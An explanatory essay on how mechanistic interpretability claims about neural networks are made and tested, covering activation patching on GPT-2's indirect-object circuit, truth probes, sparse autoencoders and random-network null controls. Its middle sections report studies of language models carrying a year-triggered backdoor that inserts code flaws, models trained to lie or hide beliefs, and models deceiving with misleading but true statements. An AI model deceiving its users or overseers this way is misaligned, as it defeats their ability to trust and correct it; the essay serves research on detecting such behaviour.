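# Claiming to know what happens inside an AI system: how such claims are made and checked, and what follows when they are wrong

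## What researchers look at inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. It produces mechanism claims, which are statements that a network carries out a particular procedure, represents a particular concept, or relied on a particular piece of information when it produced an answer. Test scores measure only the outputs, and two networks can give the same answers on a test while one uses a sound method and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason to examine a network's internals.

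A neural network turns an input, such as the opening of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The fixed numbers used in these steps are called parameters. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use for experiments, has 124 million parameters, according to *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), a study of what experiments can establish about a network's method. Developers choose the network's layout and training data, and an automatic procedure then gradually adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms and almost never do.

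A network can learn a method that no programmer would have chosen. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2) by using a Fourier transform, a technique that re-expresses numbers as waves, which researchers discovered only afterwards. They also cite image classifiers that recognise a fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding it. The parameters carry no labels, so researchers have to infer how a network works. Sharkey and colleagues divide this work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal.

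### Parts, activations and the tools for reading them

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a running list of 768 numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In each of 12 successive layers, 12 attention heads carry information from one token's list to another's, and a block of neurons then processes each list separately. Both the heads and the neurons add their results to the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's list into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more likely it is to come next.

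A component is any part of the network that researchers can examine separately, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. Researchers count from zero, so head 9.9 is the tenth head of the tenth layer. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a component produces while the network processes an input. Activations change with every word, unlike parameters, which stay the same from one input to the next. Barez and colleagues give a very simple example, a neuron whose activation is large when the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. When a researcher turns this neuron up or down, the output shifts towards or away from blue things.

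Many neurons respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated to a human reader, so researchers often look for features, which are patterns of activation across many neurons that they take to stand for one concept. Refusal is a much-studied example. In some language models, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across its numbers, that makes the model more likely to refuse a request when they add it and less likely when they subtract it. Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal.

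One common tool for finding information in a network's activations is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect one chosen kind of information. Barez and colleagues describe models that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. In a later study, researchers trained probes to predict from activations whether this hidden trigger was active. The probes scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

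Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not require anyone to decide in advance what to look for. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few active features from a long list. Training penalises both the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations and the total size of the feature values. The second penalty pushes most of those values to zero. For the 768 numbers of GPT-2 small's residual stream, a sparse autoencoder with eight times as many features would have 6,144. One common design allows only a fixed number of them, say 32, to be active for any token. The features have no names, so a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and proposes what it stands for.

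Components that work together form a circuit. The standard small example has two attention heads. Suppose "Ada Lovelace" has appeared in a text and "Ada" appears again. A previous-token head has already stored, alongside "Lovelace", the information that "Ada" came just before it. An induction head uses that information to find "Lovelace" and raises its score as the next word.

Finding information in activations does not show that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use interventions, changing activations and observing the effect on the output. The crudest intervention sets a component's output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the signal's usual level, so many researchers instead substitute the component's average activation over a set of comparable inputs. This removes what varies from input to input and keeps the rest.

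### A shared test case: indirect object identification

Much of the work on mechanism claims uses the same small task, indirect object identification. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task for this kind of analysis, partly because a short procedure solves it: find the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

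The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the gap between the two logits averaged 3.56. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The percentage compares only the two names, so a model can rank Mary above John and still put a third word first. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same model, reports 79.7% accuracy on the task.

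The circuit that Wang and colleagues found contains 26 of the network's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads detect that the name has occurred before. Induction heads, which rely on previous-token heads, produce the same signal less directly. Subject-inhibition heads then carry the signal to the last word of the prompt, where it steers the name-mover heads away from "John". The name movers copy the remaining name into the prediction. When Wang and colleagues tested this last role directly, the three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) placed on average 0.59 of their attention on the right name. In a separate test of copying, they reproduced the name in front of them more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Two classes fit the three-step procedure less well. Negative name movers push against the right answer, which Wang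 and colleagues suggest may be a hedge against confident mistakes. Backup name movers take over the copying when the regular ones are disabled.

The backup heads were a surprise. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the gap between the two names fell by only 5%.

To measure the faithfulness of the whole account, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation and found that the circuit alone reached 87% of the full network's score gap. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the network and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did for random selections of heads, but a deliberate search found selections for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, most of the original gap of 3.56, so the circuit leaves out something the full network can use when those heads are missing. The account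 also led to a correct prediction that if the network works by spotting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. With an extra sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, while with an extra mention of John the error rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

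The task has stayed in use because it is easy to score and has a published answer to compare against. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives both reasons for choosing it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which studies how networks appear to repair themselves after an intervention, used the circuit as an outside check because other people had already worked out the roles of its heads. The task's fame is also a drawback, because a good answer may come from recalling the literature without any analysis. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which is about AI systems that do interpretability research, prints an answer in which GPT-5 lists the circuit's "canonical" heads from earlier publications.

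### One intervention, step by step

Activation patching is the intervention researchers most often use to find which components matter for a task like this one. It copies an activation from one run of the network into another. The steps here follow TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a teaching notebook for a free software library.

The researcher first runs the network on a normal prompt, "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", and saves all the activations. The researcher measures success as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", which averages +3.55 over eight prompts of this type.

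Next comes an altered prompt, identical except that Mary now gives the bag. The right continuation has become "John", and the same subtraction gives −3.55. (The figures mirror each other because the eight prompts form four pairs, each member being the altered version of the other.)

The third run uses the altered prompt again, with one change. When the calculation reaches head 9.9, the researcher discards that head's output and puts in the output saved from the normal run. Everything downstream then proceeds as usual, on the altered sentence plus one transplanted activation. If the head matters, the prediction should move back towards "Mary". The usual score for the movement is

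(patched − altered) ÷ (normal − altered),

which is 0 when the copy changes nothing and 1 when it restores the normal answer completely. A patched value of −1.42, to take an invented figure, would give 2.13 ÷ 7.10, or 0.30. The score can also fall below 0, when the copy makes matters worse, or rise above 1.

Repeating this for all 144 heads in the notebook shows that only a handful stand out: early heads such as 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9, middle heads such as 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, and a few late ones including 9.9. Patching the residual stream one position at a time shows that the information sits at the name just before "gave", the one word that differs between the two prompts, until layers 7 and 8, where it moves to the final word. These results agree with the circuit Wang and colleagues described, and the analysis was much quicker than theirs.

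The meaning of such a map depends on the pair of prompts. Both prompts here contain the same two names in the same opening clause. A component that only registers that John and Mary are names produces much the same activation in both runs, so copying that activation has little effect, even if the component is essential to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several other alterations for this task, such as reversing the order of the names or replacing all of them, each of which traces a different property. They also stress that the results hold only for the kind of prompts used.

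The direction of copying also matters. Copying normal activations into the altered run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying altered activations into the normal run tests whether the component is necessary for producing it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show why the two tests can disagree. If a component needs signals from both A and B, restoring A alone does not bring back the answer, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either signal is enough, restoring A works and corrupting A does no damage. The backup name movers create the second situation, which is why disabling the regular name movers had so little effect.

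Patching single heads can therefore miss a good deal. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched single heads on the same task with 500 prompts, measuring the gap between the two names. They detected only one of the three name movers, although every head they detected belonged to the published circuit. Which heads stood out also depended on the analyst's settings. Wang and colleagues had needed a finer method, path patching, which passes the copied activation only along chosen routes and so shows which component feeds which. Plain patching is still common. For example, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses it, with the same recovery score, to study how language models count letters in a word.

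### Who relies on these claims

Anyone with a web browser can rerun the notebook, because GPT-2 small is public. Most people with a stake in a claim about a model's mechanism cannot check it so easily. Other researchers build on the claim, a developer may consider it when deciding whether to release a system, and a regulator may have to judge the developer's reasoning. A patient or loan applicant may be subject to the system's decisions without ever hearing of the claim. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) names medical diagnostics, autonomous systems and financial regulation as fields where decision-makers do not use such findings because they cannot certify them.

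The most obvious obstacle is access. Patching requires reading and overwriting activations, and Barez and colleagues note that outsiders often cannot do this with deployed systems. Even with access, the work takes computing power, time and training. Experts can also disagree. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind one behaviour, until a third study found that both were partly right and that their methods had made them impossible to compare.

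## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

Some disagreements about mechanisms begin with the wording of the claim. Suppose a research team announces, "We found the direction the model uses for truth." One reader takes this to mean that a probe can sort true sentences from false ones using the model's activations. Another concludes that the model knows what is true, so a developer could catch it lying. The team would need different experiments to establish each claim, and readers can't tell from the announcement which experiments it ran.

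Mechanism claims like this one can be ordered by how much they assert. Evidence for a weaker claim does not support what a stronger claim adds to it.

| Rung | What the team would be claiming | What it would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | A probe can tell from the activations whether a sentence is true. | The probe is accurate on new sentences, including ones where truth comes apart from the properties that usually go with it. |
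| 2. Influence | Changing the activations along this direction changes which sentences the model treats as true. | Interventions along the direction shift the answers, and equally large changes in other directions do not. |
| 3. Sufficiency or necessity | The direction is enough for the model to tell true from false, or the model cannot do so without it. | The ability survives when only this direction carries information about the sentence, or collapses when the team removes the direction. |
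| 4. Algorithm | The network works out whether a sentence is true by a particular series of steps and records the result here. | Interventions on each intermediate step have the predicted effect, on inputs where rival procedures would behave differently. |
| 5. State | The model believes some sentences, and lies when it asserts the opposite. | The direction plays the part in the model's behaviour that a stated definition of belief requires. |

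The lower part of the ladder is based on an older distinction, made by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, between questions about association (do A and B go together?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (in this one case, would changing A have changed B?). *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to refusal. If a probe predicts from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, the researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer. The layer may play no part in refusing, since an earlier layer could encode some other concept that affects both these activations and the refusal. If the researcher changes the activations and the model then refuses more often, the researcher may say that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested.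 That result does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals).

### Reading truth from activations

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) make a top-rung claim in their title, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, but their evidence is from the bottom rung. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and recorded a language model's activations as it read each one. They then trained a small classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model, compared with 50% for guessing. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% on the activations of BERT, an older language model, which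 suggests that the wording of the statements did not reveal which ones were true.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment on a larger model with similar results, then tested the probes on negated statements. Probes that had scored 81% to 83% on scientific facts scored 37% to 41%, worse than guessing, on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Levinstein and Herrmann next trained new probes on all the original statements and on 550 negated statements about companies. These probes scored only 53% to 60% on the negated facts, even though they had been trained on the un-negated version of each one.

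The original probes had probably learned something that only correlated with truth in the training sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann list candidates such as "true and contains no negation", "true and easy to verify online" and "commonly believed". A probe for any of these would have done well on the original test. The problem is hard to remove because researchers can train a truth probe only on sentences they can label with confidence, and most of those are widely believed. A truth detector would be most useful for sentences whose truth nobody is sure of.

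Contrast-consistent search, a method that Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs made up of a sentence and its negation, and rewards the probe when the two probabilities add up to 1 and stay away from one half. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on simple factual sentences, accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%. In two of the three layers they examined, the probes had learned to spot negation: they gave ordinary sentences average scores of 0.97 and 0.99, and negated ones 0.04 and 0.01. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better training would not cure this, because the requirement fits far too many properties. For any sentence *x* and any property *P*,

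Pr(*x* is true and has *P*) + Pr(*x* is false or lacks *P*) = 1.

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore meet the requirement as well as a probe for truth.

Three years later, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) turned this worry into three tests. Each test separates truth from one property that usually accompanies it. These properties are how probable the answer is for the model, whether it agrees with the beliefs of a character the model is playing, and whether it follows instructions. In the test on instructions, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to classify "(13)" and "[11]" as true or false, so the true answer breaks the instruction. All eight probes from earlier work failed at least one test. A new probe, trained on elementary facts that included answers in conflict with the instructions,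 passed all three. The claim that truth can be read from activations therefore has better support than it had in 2023, although the tests rule out only these three alternatives. The claim also needs a null control because, as Joshi and colleagues note, some interpretation scores are high even on random structure.

### From reading to using

An accurate probe may be reading information that the network never uses. Levinstein and Herrmann explain this with an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor forecasts prices well by reversing the uncle's tips, but the uncle does not believe those forecasts or trade on them. Similarly, a probe can turn activations into correct judgements that play no part in the network's computation. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions from Jacqueline Harding's work for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property.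 The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use the pattern for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires interventions. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark combined probes with causal experiments and concluded that language models, at sufficient scale, represent the truth of a statement linearly, as a direction in their activations. According to Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), criticism from Levinstein and Herrmann directly influenced this work, including its new datasets. The causal experiments provide evidence that this direction influences the model's behaviour, which a probe alone could not show. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a probe detected a concept accurately, but pushing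 the activations along the same direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

A direction can influence a model without being necessary, like the name-mover heads in the indirect-object circuit, which have backup heads that can take over if they are removed. To claim that a model needs its truth direction, the team would have to remove it, for instance by fixing the activations' value along that direction at its average, and show that the model no longer separates true statements from false ones. To claim that the direction is enough, the team would have to hold everything else at its average and show that the model still separates them.

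Even a direction that passed both tests would only be the place where a result appears, and a claim about an algorithm has to explain how the network arrives at that result. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) worked out one possible way in a single-layer toy transformer. Their training data placed true statements near other true statements and false ones near other false ones, so recognising which kind of text it was reading helped the network predict what came next. Azaria and Mitchell had guessed at a similar reason, that a text containing "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to call this a misconception. The toy network memorised individual facts within a few training steps and only much later learned to separate true from false along a line. Ravfogel and colleagues also found supporting evidence in pretrained language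 models, which makes the algorithm a serious hypothesis about large models. To establish it for a particular model, a researcher would have to intervene on that model's intermediate steps and rule out other mechanisms that could produce the same direction.

### Knowing, believing and lying

Azaria and Mitchell often put "know" and "believes" in quotation marks in the body of their paper, but the title has none, and they also write of extracting the model's "internal belief". Williams and colleagues set out the standard philosophical account of lying and deception. A person lies by asserting something false that he or she does not believe, and deceives by intentionally causing a false belief in someone else. A joke, a line of fiction or an honest mistake can be false without being a lie. Lying therefore requires beliefs and the ability to make assertions, and deception requires intentions.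 Philosophers disagree about whether current models have any of these.

Levinstein and Herrmann treat whether models have beliefs as largely an empirical question. They reject the argument that a system built to predict the next word cannot have beliefs, because keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict words. Williams and colleagues report that the two philosophers later proposed four criteria that a representation can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree. A researcher using these criteria would report how belief-like a representation is, and in which respects.

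Whether a lie detector has worked also depends on how a lie is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three language models, which responded both as ordinary assistants and as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even when it suits the character, because the user receives the same falsehood either way. Many of the eight earlier probes failed to flag such statements reliably. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) use a narrower definition, which requires the model to believe that the statement is false in the context where it makes it. They point out that a role-playing prompt may lead a model to adopt the false belief sincerely. A probe that followed the character's beliefs would therefore fail under von Klinski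 and colleagues' definition but could be right under Cooney and colleagues'.

Even with a definition, someone still has to establish what the model believes. A model trained to call the sky green might have come to believe it, or might have learned only to give that answer. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of models trained to hide something and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They then trained 13 models of their own and kept only answers in which the chain of thought clearly showed the hidden belief. One model, trained to treat the user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender, chose feminine word endings when it translated the user's sentence into French. That is better evidence of a belief than the denial alone, because the model used the information in a task that didn't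 ask about it.

The detectors did badly on these models. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, for which guessing gives 0.50. Two probes and a classifier based on answer probabilities had reached medians of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie, but they reached only 0.50 to 0.65 on the models with trained-in lies. An AI judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, partly because the selection had favoured lies that showed up in it. Some bias of this kind is hard to avoid, because anyone who has confirmed that a model believes the opposite of what it says has already detected the lie by other means. Cooney and colleagues think that lie detectors could plausibly help with an audit, but that they are far from able to support a statement such as "this model does not believe it has that goal" with 95%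 confidence.

Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false.

### What a measurement assumes

The conclusions drawn from an intervention also depend on assumptions. Suppose the team adds its truth direction to the activations while the model answers true-or-false questions, and the model now answers "true" more often. To conclude that the model judges truth by means of this direction, the team has to assume that the addition changed nothing else that matters, such as the model's estimate of how common a sentence is, and did not activate a pathway that is normally idle. It also has to assume that the number of "true" answers measures judgement and not a readiness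 to agree. Researchers call these identification assumptions, meaning conditions that must hold for a measurement to support a particular causal claim.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate identifiability with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and only an experiment with a magnet can distinguish them. Similarly, a set of experiments on a neural network may narrow the possible mechanisms to a group without singling out one. The mechanism is then not identifiable from those experiments, however many times the researcher repeats them.

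*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists assumptions behind the common methods. Activation patching assumes that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that patching does not activate dormant parallel pathways, and that the score reflects the property of interest. Work with sparse autoencoders often assumes that the features are the network's own units rather than one of many ways to divide up its activations. Leask and colleagues cast some doubt on that assumption when they found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one for the same model.

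These assumptions are still needed when a circuit's faithfulness score is high. The indirect-object circuit's 87% faithfulness score measures what the circuit can do by itself, and other heads may still contribute when the network runs normally.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers, chosen to cover four families of methods, to see whether they stated their assumptions. None had a section on identification assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four did not state them at all. Five papers presented a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separating the score from the assumptions, and three more did so with caveats. The only two that kept them clearly apart were critiques of existing methods. One person did the coding. Lin and Liu counted *Interpretability in the Wild* as a partial case, which seems fair because Wang and colleagues reported the backup heads and the selections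 of heads for which their circuit failed, but did not present completeness as a condition of their claim.

Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers, and neither recorded a dedicated section on assumptions in any of them. The other counts depended on the coding rules. The number of papers that put a score in place of an assumption ranged from 19 to 26, depending on whether disagreements between the coders were settled for or against the paper. The coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

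These coders saw titles, abstracts and publication details, not full texts. An abstract seldom reveals whether a paper has a section on assumptions further in, so the zero out of 30 is weaker evidence than it looks, and the ten papers whose main text the first coder searched carry more weight. Lin and Liu present the audit as support for their proposal and not as an estimate of how common the omission is. The proposal asks authors who make causal claims to do five things:

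1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the identification strategy, meaning the kind of evidence and reasoning that is supposed to single out the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, run a test that could refute it, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
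5. Discuss how the conclusions change if the key assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu take the habit of stating assumptions from economics, where authors routinely explain what their causal estimates depend on. They concede that the new sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for assumptions that a result could contradict.

### One mechanism, or a description that serves a purpose

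The word "the" in "the direction the model uses for truth" raises the question of whether a network has one true mechanism to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think that it does. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that concern the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that really exist in it, trace an unbroken chain of causes, and can be refuted. On their view, a network that has learned to generalise already contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour, and a researcher's account is good to the extent that it predicts the activations at each layer. This standard is stricter than producing the same outputs, and it suits the algorithm rung of the ladder.

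One argument for trusting an account of a network's internals adapts a well-known defence of scientific theories, that it would be a miracle if a theory far from the truth kept making accurate new predictions. Trained networks make accurate predictions on new data, so their internal structure probably corresponds to something in the world. Similarly, an account that predicts a network's activations layer by layer and passes causal tests probably describes what the network does. The argument gives a good reason to expect some structure inside a successful network. It gives a much weaker reason to think only one account of that structure is correct, because two different accounts might predict the same activations equally well.

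Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that there is a single correct way to divide up a network. They would judge each way by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating one of these levels as the real one. Similarly, sparse autoencoders of different sizes split a network's activations into coarser or finer features, which looks like a failure only if one expects a single true list of features.

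The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what concepts its audience already has, what the audience wants to do with it and how much precision that requires. Williams and colleagues do not treat all descriptions as equal, since one that wrongly predicts the effect of an intervention is a poor guide for anyone who wants to intervene.

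The disagreement affects wording. If there is one mechanism to find, a team that writes "the direction the model uses for truth" has to rule out other candidates, and a second team that reports a different direction contradicts it. If the right explanation depends on its purpose, the team should name that purpose, as in "a direction that flags false answers to simple factual questions in this model", and the second team may have had a different purpose. Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state the quantity they measured, the interventions they allowed and the possibilities they cannot tell apart from their evidence, which works on either view. The team could then write, "Changing the activations along this direction changes the model's true-or-false answers to the questions we tested. Our experiments do not distinguish truth from what people commonly believe."

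## Checking that the method does not find the mechanism where there is none

A carefully worded claim is still worthless if the method behind it would have given the same finding for a network without the mechanism. Researchers check for this with a null control, in which they repeat the analysis on a system that certainly lacks the mechanism, such as the dead fish used in the best-known example, and see whether the analysis reports one anyway.

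### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a functional MRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. Standard software then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest in each of 8,064 voxels, the small blocks into which the scanner divides space. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 voxels appeared to respond, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

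A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if only chance is at work. At a threshold of 0.001, pure noise produces one false result per thousand tests on average, so 8,064 tests should produce about eight. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel remained significant, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25. The main software packages already included such corrections, but many researchers left them out. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues reported that only 60% to 75% of the brain-imaging studies published in each of five journals in 2008 had made such corrections.

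The false result in the salmon study came from a statistical mistake that can be fixed by correcting for multiple tests. Neural networks pose a harder problem because even a network with random weights responds to its input in a systematic way, and the correction does not remove real patterns.

### Rerunning the analysis on random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran an early check of this kind on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. They replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and drew the maps again. Two methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps however much of the network was random. Their maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no network.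 The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which Méloux and colleagues have since revised, turns the idea into a statistical test for any method that yields a score. The procedure is:

1. Choose the score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
2. Run the analysis on the trained network and record the score.
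3. Make a number of copies of the network, *B*, with the same layout but random weights.
4. Repeat the whole analysis on every copy, including the training of any probe.
5. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) ÷ (*B* + 1).

The word "whole" in step 4 means that an analyst who tries a probe on twelve layers and reports the best one has to do the same for each random copy. Otherwise the analyst compares the best of twelve attempts with a single attempt, which repeats the mistake in the salmon example.

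The added 1s count the trained network as one of the candidates. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to have any rank among the *B* + 1 networks, so it would rank first with probability 1/(*B* + 1). That is also the smallest p-value the test can give. With 20 random copies it is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 copies it is about 0.0099.

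In an invented example, a probe reads from a trained network's activations whether a sentence is true, with 85% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The same kind of probe, trained on 20 copies of the network with random weights, scores 78% on average, with a range from 75% to 81%. The original probe therefore beats guessing by 35 points, but 28 of those points are available without training the network, and only 7 come from that training. None of the probes on the random copies reached 85%, so the p-value is 1/21. If one had, it would be 2/21, or about 0.095.

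A reader needs both the 7-point gain and the p-value. If the random copies had all scored within a tenth of a point of 78%, a trained network at 78.5% would also have had a p-value of 1/21, even though the gain would be too small to matter. The reader also needs the raw scores, because the size of a gain depends on the scale. The improvement from 78% to 85% is a fifth of the trained network's margin over guessing, but it also removes about a third of the errors.

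### What probes find in an untrained BERT

Méloux and colleagues gave random weights to BERT, the older language model used for comparison in the lie-detection work. They fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then tested every layer for correlations between the main directions of variation in these averages and the labels, deliberately without correcting for the number of tests. Some correlations passed the threshold of p < 0.05. A simple probe also predicted the labels better than chance, even though the network had not been trained.

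The correlations are chance findings, like those in the salmon study, and Méloux and colleagues expect that a standard correction would remove them. The probe, by contrast, succeeds because the random network passes on information about sentiment that was already in the sentence. The network still assigns each word its own fixed list of numbers, so the average over a sentence keeps some trace of which words it contained. A probe can learn that the trace of "awful" goes with bad reviews.

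A larger experiment applied the full test, with 1,000 sentences and 100 random copies of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The gap between the trained network and the copies did widen in the later layers. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

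A third experiment shows that a claim can pass the control. The task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produce in Pythia-160m, a small open language model. The random copies kept the trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network, but their later layers were random. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, which fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers preserved more of the information, and by the end of the network the trained model's result was about 25 standard deviations above the random copies. The trained layers therefore do something with geographic information that the embeddings alone do not explain.

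Méloux and colleagues use such cases to separate four kinds of failure that researchers often group together as "fragility". The first is estimation error, when a result reflects luck, a particular random seed or many tests run without correction. The second is poor fit, when even the best explanation of the permitted kind matches the network badly, as a straight-line probe would if the network stored a concept along a curve. The third occurs when several incompatible explanations fit equally well, so the evidence cannot identify the mechanism. The fourth is measuring something other than what the claim is about, such as citing a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes sentiment.

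The film-review experiment has both estimation error and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and null controls expose much of the mismatch. Neither helps when several explanations fit the evidence equally well.

### Readable features in random transformers

Sparse autoencoders seem especially exposed to this problem, because their features get names only after training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several altered versions of each:

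- a version with random numbers in place of all the weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each original block of weights;
- the same, except that the trained embeddings stayed in place;
- the model as it stood before training began;
- a noise control, which kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random numbers every time, so that no word ever looked the same twice.

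They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored them automatically. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote an explanation of each feature, then used that explanation to judge whether the words marked in a set of passages activate the feature. The more accurate these judgements were, the higher the feature's score.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap was wider in the smallest models, so the score was least informative for the larger models, which are the hardest to interpret. Heap and colleagues repeated part of the work with ten times as much training data for the autoencoders and found the same pattern.

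The features themselves differed between the random and trained networks. In the random networks, many were active on a single word, such as "small", "tasks" or "papers". Such features are easy to explain but do not show what a network has learned. One feature from the eighth layer of the trained model was active on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained networks had features that covered many different tokens and were still easy to explain.

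This measure is preliminary, and all the models came from one family. But the result suggests that autoencoders do capture something learned in trained networks, and that the usual average score cannot show it. Anyone who cites a high score as evidence of learned concepts should also report the score for a random network.

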